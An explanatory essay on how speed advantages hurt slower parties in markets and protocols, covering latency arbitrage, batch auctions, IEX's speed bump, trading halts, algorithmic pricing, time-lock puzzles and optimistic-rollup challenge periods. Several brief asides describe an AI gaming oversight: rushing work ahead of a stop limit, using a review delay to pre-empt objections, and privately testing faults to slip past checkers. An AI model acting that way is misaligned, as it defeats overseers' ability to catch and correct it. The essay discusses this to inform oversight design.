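A stock exchange has more control over fast users than a website does, because it knows who its traders are and every order passes through its computers. But its traders also compete with one another, so the exchange needs a rule for which orders to fill first, and that rule largely determines how much traders gain from being faster.

### Why a few microseconds are worth money

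Most exchanges keep an order book, a list of standing offers to buy or sell at stated prices. Many of these offers come from market makers, firms that are always ready to buy and sell and earn the spread, the small difference between their buying and selling prices. The exchange's computer handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival.

Suppose a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at $10.01 when public news makes them worth $10.05. She tries to cancel, while nine equally fast traders try to buy at the old price. All ten send their messages at the same instant, but the exchange processes them one at a time, so she has a one-in-ten chance of being first. Otherwise one of the traders gains $40 at her expense, even though all ten had the same information.

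Fast traders can trade against a market maker's outdated price before the market maker updates it, which is called sniping or latency arbitrage. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) blames the design of the market. An exchange that handles orders one at a time rewards whoever is first, even by a millionth of a second, so the reward doesn't disappear as everyone gets faster. The paper estimates that arbitrage between S&P 500 futures in Chicago and a fund that tracks the same share index was worth about $75 million a year. Traders spend part of this money on faster equipment, which benefits nobody if rivals buy it too. Market makers cover their losses by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, which makes trading more expensive for other investors.

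### What the races cost

An ordinary order book record shows who traded but not who tried and failed, so it doesn't show the races between traders. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained the missing messages through the legal powers of the UK's financial regulator. Their data cover about 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange for the 350 largest companies listed there, over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants sent messages about the same share at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

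A typical share among the 100 largest had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, roughly a ten-thousandth of the time a human brain may need to process a complex image. In about 4% of races, the loser's message had reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

Races made up 22% of trading volume in these shares. The average race was worth about £2, and in a fifth of races the winner lost money within a second. Six firms accounted for 82% of race wins and 87% of race losses. Those six took about 80% of the offers traded in races, and everyone else supplied 58% of them, so on balance money flowed from slower firms to the fastest ones.

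The cost to trading outside the races was about half a basis point (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent), or 50p on a £10,000 trade. Investors paid a spread of just over 3 basis points, which Aquilina and colleagues calculate would be 17% lower without latency arbitrage. They estimate the worldwide total for shares at about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion that depends mainly on how close together messages must be to count as one race. This estimate extrapolates from two months of data from one exchange, and Budish, a co-author of the study, also co-wrote the best-known proposal for ending the races. The London figures are firmer because they come from a complete record of who tried to trade and when.

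Aquilina and colleagues think that ordinary households needn't worry about a cost this small. Trading has also become cheaper overall since machines replaced people on the trading floor. Someone who buys shares once a month isn't competing on speed, and benefits from competition among fast firms. Being slow loses money mainly for a party that leaves an offer open for others to accept. A company does this when it authorises its purchasing agent to accept any deal on fixed terms.

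### Collecting orders into batches

Budish and colleagues propose replacing continuous trading with batch auctions, held, for example, every tenth of a second. The exchange collects sealed orders during each interval, finds the price at which buyers and sellers want to trade the same amount, and makes all the trades at that price.

Suppose that during one interval buyers bid for 300 shares at up to $10.05, 200 at up to $10.03 and 400 at up to $10.01. Sellers offer 200 shares at $10.00 or more, 200 at $10.02 or more and 300 at $10.04 or more. The exchange adds up the orders at each price.

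| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer |
|---|---|---|
| $10.01 | 900 | 200 |
| $10.02 | 500 | 400 |
| $10.03 | 500 | 400 |
| $10.04 | 300 | 700 |

The price is $10.03, because any higher price would leave more shares on offer than buyers want. Of the 400 shares traded, the buyers willing to pay $10.05 get all 300 they wanted at $10.03, and those whose limit was $10.03 share the remaining 100. It makes no difference whose order arrived first within the interval.

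Batching helps the market maker from the earlier example because she usually has time to cancel before the auction. If she doesn't, the nine traders who want her shares have to outbid one another, which pushes the price up to about $10.05, roughly what her shares are worth.

The first protection depends on the length of the interval. News can arrive at any moment in it, and a trader is exposed only if it arrives too late for her to respond but early enough for a faster rival. If she needs a time *L*, her rival needs *l*, and the interval *T* is longer than *L*, the share of news that exposes her is

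(*L* − *l*)/*T*.

In an auction held every second, a trader who takes 100 milliseconds to react is exposed about 10% of the time to a rival who reacts almost instantly. A lead of 10 microseconds in an auction held every tenth of a second matters for only one piece of news in 10,000, so hardly anyone would pay for it. But a person who takes 5 minutes to react would need auctions 50 minutes apart to reduce her exposure to 10%. Hourly auctions would reduce it to about 8%, and everyone else would wait half an hour on average to trade. Someone has to decide which slow participants the market should protect, because protecting slower ones makes everyone else wait longer.

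The second protection depends on competition. If only one fast trader wants the shares, he can buy them at the old price because nobody bids against him. An AI system bargaining with one person also has no competitor, so only the length of the interval protects the person.

Even a long interval removes only the advantage of reacting quickly. In an hour, a machine may read every public document about a company while a person reads one, and it will then bid with better information.

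Budish and colleagues also told the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, that batching should make brief crashes less likely, because market makers could offer more shares at each price and computers would have time to keep up with the market. This is a reasonable prediction by the design's proponents, not a test of it. Batching is a familiar technique, since many exchanges already open the day with an auction. The Taiwan Stock Exchange matched orders in batches throughout the day until March 2020, then moved to continuous trading. Exchanges that sell fast connections and data have little reason to switch from continuous trading to batches.

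### Speed bumps

A less drastic remedy is to delay orders slightly. In June 2016 the US stock-market regulator, the SEC (2016), approved IEX as a national exchange. IEX sends most incoming orders through a coil of cable that delays them by 350 microseconds, about the time light takes to travel 70 kilometres through glass fibre. According to the CAIA Association, an industry body, the delay is the same for all users, nobody can pay to avoid it, and IEX's own price data also pass through the coil.

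Delaying everyone's messages by 350 microseconds leaves them in the same order, but the delay still helps because prices from other exchanges reach IEX's computer without passing through the coil. An investor can tell IEX to keep her order halfway between the best buying and selling prices elsewhere. When those prices change, IEX has usually adjusted her order before a sniper's order gets through the coil, so she doesn't need to be fast herself. The delay doesn't protect an order at a fixed price, because IEX doesn't move it.

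The delay raised a legal question about how slow a market may be. US exchanges must respect a better price on another exchange, but only if that price is automated and immediately available. The SEC explained that automated markets often answered in 1 second and manual ones in 15. The rule therefore left the manual markets' prices unprotected even though those markets were only 15 times slower. Rival exchanges complained about how IEX's delay affected its prices, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Beyond the Speed Bump* (2016) recounts.

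The SEC responded by interpreting "immediate" to allow a delay too short to interfere with fair and efficient access to a price. Its staff considered a millisecond short enough because distance and equipment already cause delays of that size, according to Katten's *SEC Approves IEX as a National Securities Exchange*. An exchange that wants a delay must still write it into its rules and submit them for individual review, as the National Law Review notes.

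Delays that apply only to some orders are more controversial. An exchange can hold up attempts to accept an offer but let cancellations through at once. A market maker then has a head start, and if the delay is longer than her rivals' lead, they can no longer snipe her. But she can also advertise a good price and withdraw it when she sees prices move elsewhere, so a genuine buyer gets nothing. In 2019 ICE, a futures exchange, was able to introduce a 3-millisecond delay of this kind for gold and silver futures. In 2020 the SEC turned down a 4-millisecond version for shares on Cboe's EDGA exchange, because the exchange had not shown that the delay was fair to the traders it slowed.

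The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Investors Exchange LLC; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2025) allows IEX to open a market for options, which are contracts that give someone the right to buy or sell shares at a set price. The market would delay all incoming orders and quotes. The delay would support an optional safeguard against trades at outdated prices, which only registered market makers could use. Citadel Securities, one of the largest market makers, argued in court that the rule favoured "one sophisticated set of market participants", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026).

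In May 2026 a federal appeals court rejected Citadel's challenge to the SEC's approval of IEX's options exchange. The court found substantial evidence for the SEC's conclusions that latency arbitrage harms the options market and that IEX's software targets it accurately, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026). A US regulator can therefore lawfully approve a rule that reduces a fast party's advantage. The 350-microsecond delay is much longer than the usual winning margin in a trading race, but it does little for people because it is still far shorter than any human reaction.

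### Five seconds in May 2010

Speed bumps and batch auctions operate all the time, whereas a trading halt, or circuit breaker, stops the market only when prices move too far. The halt is supposed to give participants time to find out what is happening.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. In a joint report, the SEC and the CFTC traced the fall to one large sale in an already volatile market. At 2:32 pm an investment fund began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund had set its program to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and soon resold them, often to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In one 14-second period these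 firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The five-second pause was too short for anyone to work out what was wrong. At Zheng and Meister's ten bits per second, a trader could have processed only 50 bits, less than a short sentence. But the pause stopped the programs from trading with one another and gave buyers' orders time to build up. A pause too short for human judgment can therefore still help if the trouble comes from machines responding to each other faster than new buyers can arrive.

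The timing suggests that the pause probably caused the recovery, but a single crash can't establish this. The pause didn't protect other markets. Many individual shares kept falling after the futures steadied, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. The SEC then introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares.

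### A loss that price halts did not prevent

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's order against the firm, a technician had installed new trading software on seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a setting in the new software switched it on. The old program kept sending orders after it had already bought or sold enough. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

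Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. After trading began, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers started making the same mistake. The firm was losing about $170,000 a second on average, so a 5-minute investigation cost around $50 million.

A halt triggered by one stock's price doesn't depend on how much a firm has traded across 154 stocks. Knight's unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but the firm hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop the orders. Like TCP's window, a connected limit would have made the program stop at $2 million, however long the staff took to find the fault. Knight had instead left the decision to stop to people, which is why their speed mattered so much.

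### Do halts draw prices towards them?

Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it begins, and their sales can trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect. It gives fast traders another advantage, because they are more likely to sell in time.

In January 2016, China began using a rule that stopped trading for 15 minutes if the main index of large shares fell 5%, and closed the market for the day if it fell 7%. On 4 January, the first day of trading under the rule, the index reached the 5% limit in the early afternoon, then fell to the 7% limit within minutes of trading resuming. It hit both limits again on 7 January, when the market was open for less than 15 minutes in total. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and acknowledged that it had produced some magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt and so push prices towards the limit.

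The episode doesn't show how large the effect was. Investors were already worried about the currency and the economy, and shares fell much further that month when the rule was not in force. But the design gave investors a strong reason to sell quickly. The two limits were only two percentage points apart, and anyone who hadn't sold before the market hit the second had to hold their shares overnight.

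Studies of less dramatic price limits have had mixed results. Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found that share prices in Taiwan rose faster as they approached the upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence of a similar acceleration towards the lower one. Abad and Pascual (2007), in *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that reaches its limit goes into a short auction. The most aggressive traders there became less aggressive near the limit. US experience has also been mixed. In March 2020 a 7% fall in the S&P 500 triggered a 15-minute halt on four days, but the index did not reach the next limit, at 13%, on any of them. An industry group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, though the group included the exchanges that operate them.

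The most likely explanation for these differences is how much a trader loses by acting too late. A trader who misses the last chance to trade before a five-minute auction loses little, but one who is shut out until the next day can be ruined. This is a guess that fits the cases, since the markets differ in many other ways. The same explanation would apply to an AI agent whose overseer stops it after a certain number of doubtful actions. If the stop lasts for days, the agent has a reason to finish its most important work just before it reaches the limit.

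### Sellers that change prices at different speeds

In retail, speed can harm people who aren't competing. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, recorded hourly prices of allergy medicines at five large US online retailers for a year and a half. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them once a day, and two changed them once a week, early on Sunday.

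The fastest retailers had the lowest prices. For identical products, the other hourly retailer charged about 7% more than the fastest, the daily one 10% more, and the weekly ones 28% and 33% more. The fast retailers also reacted to the slow ones. When one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the fastest retailer changed its price for that product 13% more often over the next three days.

Customers may pay more overall when retailers differ in pricing speed, even though the faster ones charge less. In a 2021 draft of the paper, Brown and MacKay used a model fitted to these data to compare the actual market with one in which all five retailers set prices at the same time. They estimated that the differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and reduced consumer surplus, the benefit customers get beyond what they pay, by 4%. The firms with the fastest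 technology gained most. These figures depend on the model, since nobody observed the same retailers with equal speeds. The slow retailers may also charge more for other reasons, such as customers who don't compare prices.

An invented example shows how slower price changes can raise all prices. Two shops, F and S, sell the same medicine and have no costs. If a shop charges *p* dollars and its rival charges *q*, it sells 24 − 2*p* + *q* packs a week. S sets its price on Sunday and must keep it all week. The table gives prices and weekly profits in dollars.

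| | S's price | F's price | S's profit | F's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both set prices on Sunday | 8.00 | 8.00 | 128 | 128 |
| F answers S at once | 8.57 | 8.14 | 129 | 133 |
| F answers at once and follows a fixed rule | 13.00 | 12.00 | 130 | 156 |
| The shops collude and share profits equally | 12.00 | 12.00 | 144 | 144 |

In the second row, S knows that F will answer any price cut with one of its own, so a cut would win few customers. S therefore charges more than before, and F charges slightly less than S. Both shops gain, F more than S, and customers pay higher prices. S's weekly price is a commitment like those that helped slow parties in revision games, but here the fast party profits more from it.

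The third row follows the idea in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025). F's software charges $12 as long as S charges $13, but undercuts S at once if S charges anything else. S could then earn at most $128.57, so it charges $13 and earns $130. The arrangement lasts only if F leaves the software alone, because with S at $13, F would be tempted to cut its own price to $9.25 and earn $171 that week.

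F now earns more than it would by colluding, and customers pay at least as much as they would under collusion. S hasn't agreed to anything and cares only about this week's profit. Brown and MacKay show that commitment without speed would instead give most of the extra profit to S. They also show that S needn't understand the rule. If S tries out prices and keeps what works, it may learn that low prices are unprofitable, because F undercuts them so quickly. In simulations described in a later abstract, they find that this kind of learning soon leads to the same outcome.

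The evidence for this stronger effect is mostly theoretical, and the working paper has not been peer reviewed. It cites research on petrol stations that supports parts of the argument, including a study of a chain that lost its ability to watch rivals' prices quickly. That study found that unequal pricing speeds raised prices.

Making all the shops equally fast wouldn't necessarily help customers. In Brown and MacKay's earlier model, shops can keep prices high when they can all respond to one another's prices. In the invented example, customers do best when both shops set prices at the same moment and keep them for the same length of time, which is close to a batch auction. An online marketplace could require this, but Brown and MacKay point out that a marketplace that cares mostly about its sellers' profits has a reason to give some of them faster tools than others.

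### Markets of AI agents

AI agents could bring similar problems to purchases that people now negotiate themselves or don't negotiate at all. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect personal AI assistants to bargain with one another over holiday bookings, for example. They call this high-frequency negotiation, by analogy with high-frequency trading, and think users may push for ever faster rounds to get better deals. They cite early research in which more capable assistants won better terms for their users, and expect frequent bargaining to widen these differences.

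They also cite the 2010 crash as a warning, describing it as a collapse that trading algorithms triggered. The official account attributes much of it to one fund's decision to sell so much without a price limit. The comparison is still useful because the fund's program and the trading firms' programs each did what their owners had designed them to do.

Tomašev and colleagues' main proposal is to insulate agent markets, at least partly, from the rest of the economy. Agents could pay one another in their own currency, with controls and some human oversight where it can be exchanged for ordinary money. People couldn't follow the trading inside such a market, but they could limit how quickly its losses spread. If no more than $1 million an hour can leave the market and the overseers need five hours to notice a fault, at most $5 million gets out in that time. The limit would have to cover goods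 and services as well as money, because an agent that can spend its currency on a real hotel room has already taken value out. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed market would be useless, and that no company or government could insulate the agent economy alone.

Tomašev and colleagues also propose giving every user the same amount of the agents' currency to bid for shared resources such as computing power. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that a division is fair if nobody would prefer someone else's share to their own. Equal budgets keep rich users from simply outbidding poor ones. Users with better agents would still have an advantage, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, and so would users with faster agents if the market sells to whoever bids first. Holding the auctions at fixed times would deal with the advantage of speed.

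The same remedy might work for agents that take the first acceptable offer, as the buyers in Magentic Marketplace did. The marketplace could hold all proposals for a minute and then show them to the buyer's agent together. A fast seller would probably lose most of its advantage, since the order of a list had little effect on several of the models tested in that study. A restaurant owner who answers her own messages and needs ten minutes to reply would still be excluded, so the interval would have to be longer for her.

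## Cryptographic protocols: time-locks and challenge periods

The operator of a marketplace that holds back all proposals for a minute could still show them early to a favoured seller. Cryptographic protocols can protect the slower party even when a market has no operator, or has one that nobody trusts. They rely on calculations that take a minimum amount of time, or on deadlines that software enforces. Someone still has to choose how long each wait should be, which depends on how slow one party is and how fast the other might be.

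### Exchanging signatures a piece at a time

Suppose Alice and Bob want to sign a contract over the internet. Neither wants to sign first, because the other could then keep the signed copy and look for a better deal. An old solution is for each to encrypt their signature and then exchange the secret keys one bit at a time. If Bob breaks off, he has at most one more bit than Alice, so trying the remaining keys takes him at least half as much work as it takes her.

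This exchange is fair only if both sides can search equally fast. Suppose a computer tests a million keys per second, and Bob stops the exchange when he is missing 40 bits and Alice is missing 41. With one computer each, Bob needs up to 13 days and Alice up to 25. If Bob has 1,000 computers, he finishes within 18 minutes.

*Timed Commitments* (Boneh and Naor, 2000) describes a timed commitment, a sealed value that the receiver can open without the sender's help, but only after a long calculation. When Alice seals a value, she also proves to Bob that the calculation will produce it, without revealing it or making him run the calculation. Normally she opens it herself later. If she refuses, Bob runs the calculation, which takes hours or days depending on how she set it up. Each step needs the result of the step before, so owning more computers barely helps.

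To sign a contract, Alice and Bob each hide their signature behind about 40 such values and take turns revealing them, starting with the one that takes longest to calculate. Each value Alice reveals halves the work Bob would have to do to recover her signature on his own. If he breaks off, she needs about twice as many steps to recover his signature as he needs to recover hers. A different series of values lowers this ratio from 2 to about 1.6, but needs about 58 rounds instead of 40.

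Any protocol of this kind needs many rounds to be fair. If forging a signature takes *W* times as long as making or checking one, Boneh and Naor prove that a protocol with *k* rounds lets one party gain an advantage of at least a factor of *W*^(1/*k*). They suggest *W* should be at least 2^50. The advantage could then be as low as a factor of 2 with 50 rounds, but would be at least 32 with ten and 1,024 with five.

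A thousand computers let Bob do more calculations at once, but they don't finish this one any sooner, and the guarantee still requires his computers to run at about the same speed as Alice's. Alice's own thinking speed doesn't matter, because her computer does the work. An AI system that thinks a thousand times faster than she does therefore has no advantage unless it can also do this calculation faster than her computer.

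### Committing before revealing

A fast party often gains by seeing the other's move before choosing its own. If Alice bids $500 for a lease, an AI system can bid $501 a moment later. Commit-and-reveal prevents this. Each bidder first combines their bid with a long random number and sends a hash of the two, a digital fingerprint that anyone can compute from them but nobody can reverse. Without the random number, the AI system could hash every plausible bid until it found Alice's. Once all the hashes have arrived, the bidders reveal their bids and random numbers and check them against the hashes.

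Alice can now take a day to decide and the AI system a millisecond, and it makes no difference whose hash arrives first. Committing by hash protects her in the same way as sealed orders in a batch auction, without relying on an exchange to keep them secret. But hiding her choice can also deprive a slow party of an advantage, since in a revision game the fast party gives way before the deadline only because it can see what the slow one has prepared.

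The weak point of commit-and-reveal is that someone who dislikes the others' bids can refuse to reveal their own. Boneh and Naor give the example of an auction in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If unopened bids are simply ignored, a dishonest auctioneer can submit fake bids at several amounts and open only those below the winning bid, which raises the price the winner pays. The same problem affects lotteries in which participants jointly produce a random number. In his 2019 talk *Verifiable delay functions*, Boneh points out that if 20 colluding participants can each reveal or withhold a number, they have 2^20, or about a million, outcomes to choose from.

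With timed commitments, refusing to reveal a bid is pointless because the others can force it open. The bidding period has to be long enough for the slowest bidder to submit, but shorter than the time the fastest computer needs to open someone else's bid. If Alice needs a day to submit, forcing a bid open has to take more than a day on the fastest computer anyone might own. *Timed Commitments Revisited* (Ambrona, Beunardeau and Toledo, 2023) lists newer uses, including preventing front-running, in which a trader sees someone's order and trades ahead of it.

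A simpler remedy is a deposit that bidders lose if they don't reveal their bids. It has to be larger than anything a bidder could gain by staying silent, and an honest bidder whose computer crashes loses as much as a cheat does.

### Two deadlines for one trade

A hash can also link two payments so that either both happen or neither does. Suppose Alice wants to swap her bitcoin for Bob's ether. The two currencies exist on separate blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain together, so neither ledger can carry out both payments. They can link the payments with a hash time-locked contract.

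1. Alice picks a secret number and locks up her bitcoin under its hash. Bob can take the bitcoin if he publishes the number within 48 hours. Otherwise Alice gets it back.
2. Bob immediately locks up his ether under the same hash, but gives Alice only 24 hours.
3. Alice publishes the number and takes the ether.
4. Bob reads the number and uses it to take the bitcoin.

If Alice never publishes the number, both get their money back. The risk to Bob begins when she publishes it. Even if she waits almost 24 hours, he has another 24 to claim the bitcoin. If both deadlines were at 24 hours, she could take the ether in the last minute and then recover her bitcoin before he reacted. So the gap must give Bob enough time to notice the number, send his claim and have the blockchain record it. If he checks his account only once a week, he could lose everything he put in, even with a 24-hour gap.

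The slower party is therefore better off in Alice's role. If she is too slow to take the ether, the trade fails and both get their money back. She loses money only if she publishes the number so late that her own claim fails, because Bob can then take the bitcoin and keep his ether. If Bob is a program that responds within a minute, a gap of an hour may be enough.

The first deadline can also be too long. Until it passes, Alice can watch the market and complete the trade only if the price has moved in her favour. Bob can't withdraw in the meantime, so she has an option she hasn't paid for. A program in Alice's role can check prices every second until the deadline and will profit more from this option than a person who looks once.

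### Delays made of arithmetic

The two blockchains also act as the clock that measures the 24 hours. Without a clock that everyone trusts, a protocol can measure time by how long a calculation takes. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, wanted to encrypt a message so that nobody could read it before a set time. Using a short key that the receiver must find by trying every possibility would not guarantee the delay, because a thousand computers would find the key about a thousand times faster than one.

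They used repeated squaring instead. The sender multiplies two large secret prime numbers, *p* and *q*, to get *n*. The solver starts with a number *a*, squares it, and keeps the remainder after division by *n*, then does the same to each new remainder, for *t* squarings in total. The final remainder, equal to *a*^(2^*t*) mod *n*, unlocks the message. If the solver's computer does *S* squarings per second, the sender sets *t* to *S* times the number of seconds the message should stay secret.

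The sender can take a shortcut because she knows *p* and *q*. For example, let *n* be 7 × 11 = 77, *a* be 2 and *t* be 1,000. The solver's squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9 and so on, for a thousand steps. The sender calculates (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and finds that 2^1000 leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 60. She then only has to divide 2^16 by 77, and the remainder, 9, is the answer. With numbers this small, the solver could also avoid the work by noticing that the sequence repeats or by factoring 77. Neither is practical when the primes are hundreds of digits long.

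Each squaring starts from the result of the previous one, so a thousand computers are hardly faster than one. Rivest and colleagues compared this to pregnancy, since two women can't work together to have a baby in four and a half months. They knew of no good shortcut for someone who doesn't know the primes, but they hadn't proved that none exists. They acknowledged that a faster computer would still finish sooner, but thought this tolerable because consumers could buy hardware nearly as fast as an intelligence agency's.

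A puzzle of this kind also counts down only while someone is working on it, so if a solver starts a ten-year puzzle five years late, the message opens about five years late. Rivest and colleagues therefore recommended such puzzles mainly for delays of under a month. For precise timing they preferred trusted agents who publish a secret key at a set hour. The sender can split the key among five agents so that any three can restore it. The message then stays secret as long as no more than two agents are corrupt, and opens on time even if two disappear.

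An outsider who sees only the answer to a time-lock puzzle can't check it quickly, and each puzzle needs someone who knows its secret primes. *Verifiable Delay Functions* (Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues, 2018) describes functions without these drawbacks. A verifiable delay function takes a set number of consecutive steps to compute and has only one correct output, which anyone can check quickly.

*Efficient verifiable delay functions* (Wesolowski, 2018) gives a proof for repeated squaring that consists of a single number. Suppose a prover claims that *y* is the result of squaring *g* *t* times, so that *y* = *g*^(2^*t*). The checker picks a random prime number *m*. The prover divides 2^*t* by *m* to get a quotient *c* and a remainder *r*, and sends the number *z* = *g*^*c*. The checker accepts if *z*^*m* × *g*^*r* equals *y*. A true claim always passes because *mc* + *r* = 2^*t*. The checker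 can work out *r* with only about 40 squarings, even when *t* is a trillion.

One use of a delay function is to protect the lottery that participants could rig by withholding their numbers. Everyone submits a number openly within ten minutes, and the function turns the combined numbers into the result, so nobody has to come back to reveal anything. The last participant can't try out different numbers to see which would win, as long as a single run of the function takes her more than ten minutes. Because she might have chips 100 times faster than everyone else's, Boneh recommends a delay that makes honest users wait 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours.

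### The 35-year puzzle that took 20

Rivest's LCS35 puzzle shows how badly one can misjudge the top speed. He set it in April 1999 and meant it to take 35 years. It was named after the 35th anniversary of a computer science laboratory at MIT. In *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, a 2019 talk, he recalled estimating that a 1999 computer could do 3,000 squarings per second. He assumed that computers would get 22% faster each year until 2012 and 7.5% faster each year after that, so he set about 80 trillion squarings.

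Under these assumptions, a computer in 2019 would have managed about 65,000 squarings per second. Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved the puzzle on 15 April 2019 with an ordinary PC processor. His calculation took three years and three months, according to Rivest's slides, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle* (2019), so he averaged about 780,000 squarings per second, 12 times the forecast speed. A second team finished less than four weeks later after only two months of computing, averaging about 15 million squarings per second, more than 200 times the forecast. This team ran a new squaring method on programmable chips, according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT’s 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*.

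Both solvers had to do all 80 trillion squarings one after another, so the puzzle withstood parallel computing. But Rivest had underestimated how fast a single machine would become. His replacement puzzle should take at least 15 years to solve, until 2034, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019).

The second team was about 20 times faster than Fabrot in the same year. A delay long enough to hold up such a team for one day would take an ordinary PC almost three weeks. An AI system that found a faster squaring method or helped design faster chips would shorten every such delay already in use.

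A completed calculation also proves only that time has passed. If a company requires an AI system to run a 24-hour delay function before each change to its software, the output shows that reviewers had about a day to look at the change, but not that anyone did. The AI system can use the same day to prepare answers to the reviewers' objections.

### Results that stand unless someone objects

Blockchains are slow and expensive to use, so systems called rollups process payments elsewhere and post the results to a blockchain such as Ethereum. An optimistic rollup posts its results without proof. Anyone entitled to object can do so during a challenge period, usually about a week. If no one objects, the result becomes final when the period ends. Anyone who wants to move money out of the rollup has to wait until then.

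Repeating a long calculation on the blockchain to settle a dispute would be impractical, so in a common design the two sides compare their results halfway through. If the results match, the error is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. They keep halving the disputed part until they disagree about a single step, which the blockchain then carries out itself. For a calculation with a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds. The loser forfeits a deposit. A slow blockchain can therefore settle disputes between much faster parties, provided that somebody raises them.

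A checker's software usually needs far less than a week to repeat the calculation. The remaining time allows for broken servers, absent staff, and attackers who try to crowd an objection out of the blockchain. Users who don't want to wait can often sell their claim at a small discount to someone who has already checked the result, and the week still protects everyone else.

A company could also set a challenge period for an AI agent's decisions, but it would work less well. A rollup's checkers look for wrong arithmetic, which they can prove by repeating one step, but repeating a step can't prove that an agent chose a bad supplier. Reviewers would also have more time but just as many decisions to review. If an agent made a billion decisions a month and each stayed open to challenge for a week, more than 200 million would be open at any time. A challenge period also gives no protection if the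 agent's action takes effect at once and can't be undone.

### Why checkers stop checking

A challenge period needs only one successful objection, so even poor checkers can protect a system if there are enough of them. If ten independent checkers each catch a fault 30% of the time, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.7^10, or about 3%.

Ten checkers catch fewer faults together if they make the same mistakes. If all ten run the same program and miss the same faults, together they catch only 30%. In a milder case, no checker can detect a fifth of all faults, and each independently catches 37.5% of the rest. Each still catches 30% overall, but together they catch only 79%. Someone who introduces faults deliberately can choose ones the checkers are likely to miss. For example, an AI system with a copy of the checkers' software could test millions of faults in private and use one that none of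 the checkers notices.

Checkers also need a reason to keep checking. Suppose a single checker pays $10 to check a result, always recognises a false one, and earns $10,000 for reporting it. Checking covers its cost only if at least one result in 1,000 is false. If cheating is rarer than that, the checker saves money by stopping, but cheating then becomes safe and resumes. In equilibrium, the checker checks only some of the time, and one result in 1,000 is false.

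Higher penalties alone don't change the rate of cheating. They only let the checker look less often, because a smaller risk of discovery is then enough to deter cheating. To reduce cheating, a system has to make checks cheaper or increase the checker's reward for catching it. A higher penalty does help if part of it goes to the checker.

A timing gap between the checkers makes this worse. If only the first to object gets the reward, ten equally fast checkers can each expect a tenth of it, but a person competing with nine programs can expect almost nothing and will probably stop checking. That leaves only programs, which may share blind spots if they resemble one another.

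The operator can plant false results to keep checkers alert. If one result in 500 is a plant and every checker who reports it gets $10,000, each check earns $20 on average, twice its cost. Slower checkers get paid too if they report within the challenge period. This works only if checkers can't tell the planted results from real ones and don't tip each other off. The plants also train checkers to find the kinds of faults the operator thought of.

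### Beanstalk's one-day delay

In April 2022 Beanstalk, a project that issued a stablecoin (a digital currency meant to stay worth a dollar), lost about $77 million to theft, even though its rules included a one-day delay and its developers had seen the proposals behind the theft. Depositors could vote on changes to the project's software, and a two-thirds majority could put a change into effect as soon as 24 hours after it was proposed.

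The developers described the theft at a public meeting that same day, and Beanstalk has published notes and a transcript. A few days before the theft, a stranger had deposited enough of the project's coins to be allowed to make proposals. On 16 April the stranger made two. They were the first proposals the developers hadn't known about in advance. Both appeared to be the same request to donate 250,000 of the project's coins to Ukraine, which the developers found odd but harmless.

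A little over 24 hours later, in a single transaction, the attacker used borrowed money to acquire more than two-thirds of the votes, put the change into effect and emptied the project's reserves. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) gives the time as 12:24 UTC on 17 April. Some reports, such as Morris's *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (2022), put the loss much higher than the developers do. The developers say the larger totals include Beanstalk's own coins, and that the attacker got away with only the other assets.

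Beanstalk's developers said that they had a day to review the proposal and looked at it, but misunderstood it. Their account is more credible than the security firm Halborn's conclusion that the proposal "apparently went unnoticed", because theirs is more embarrassing to them. They also had the power to stop the attack, as they showed by pausing Beanstalk and switching off voting as soon as they learned of the theft. Like Wiener's operator, they had a working off switch but didn't know when to use it.

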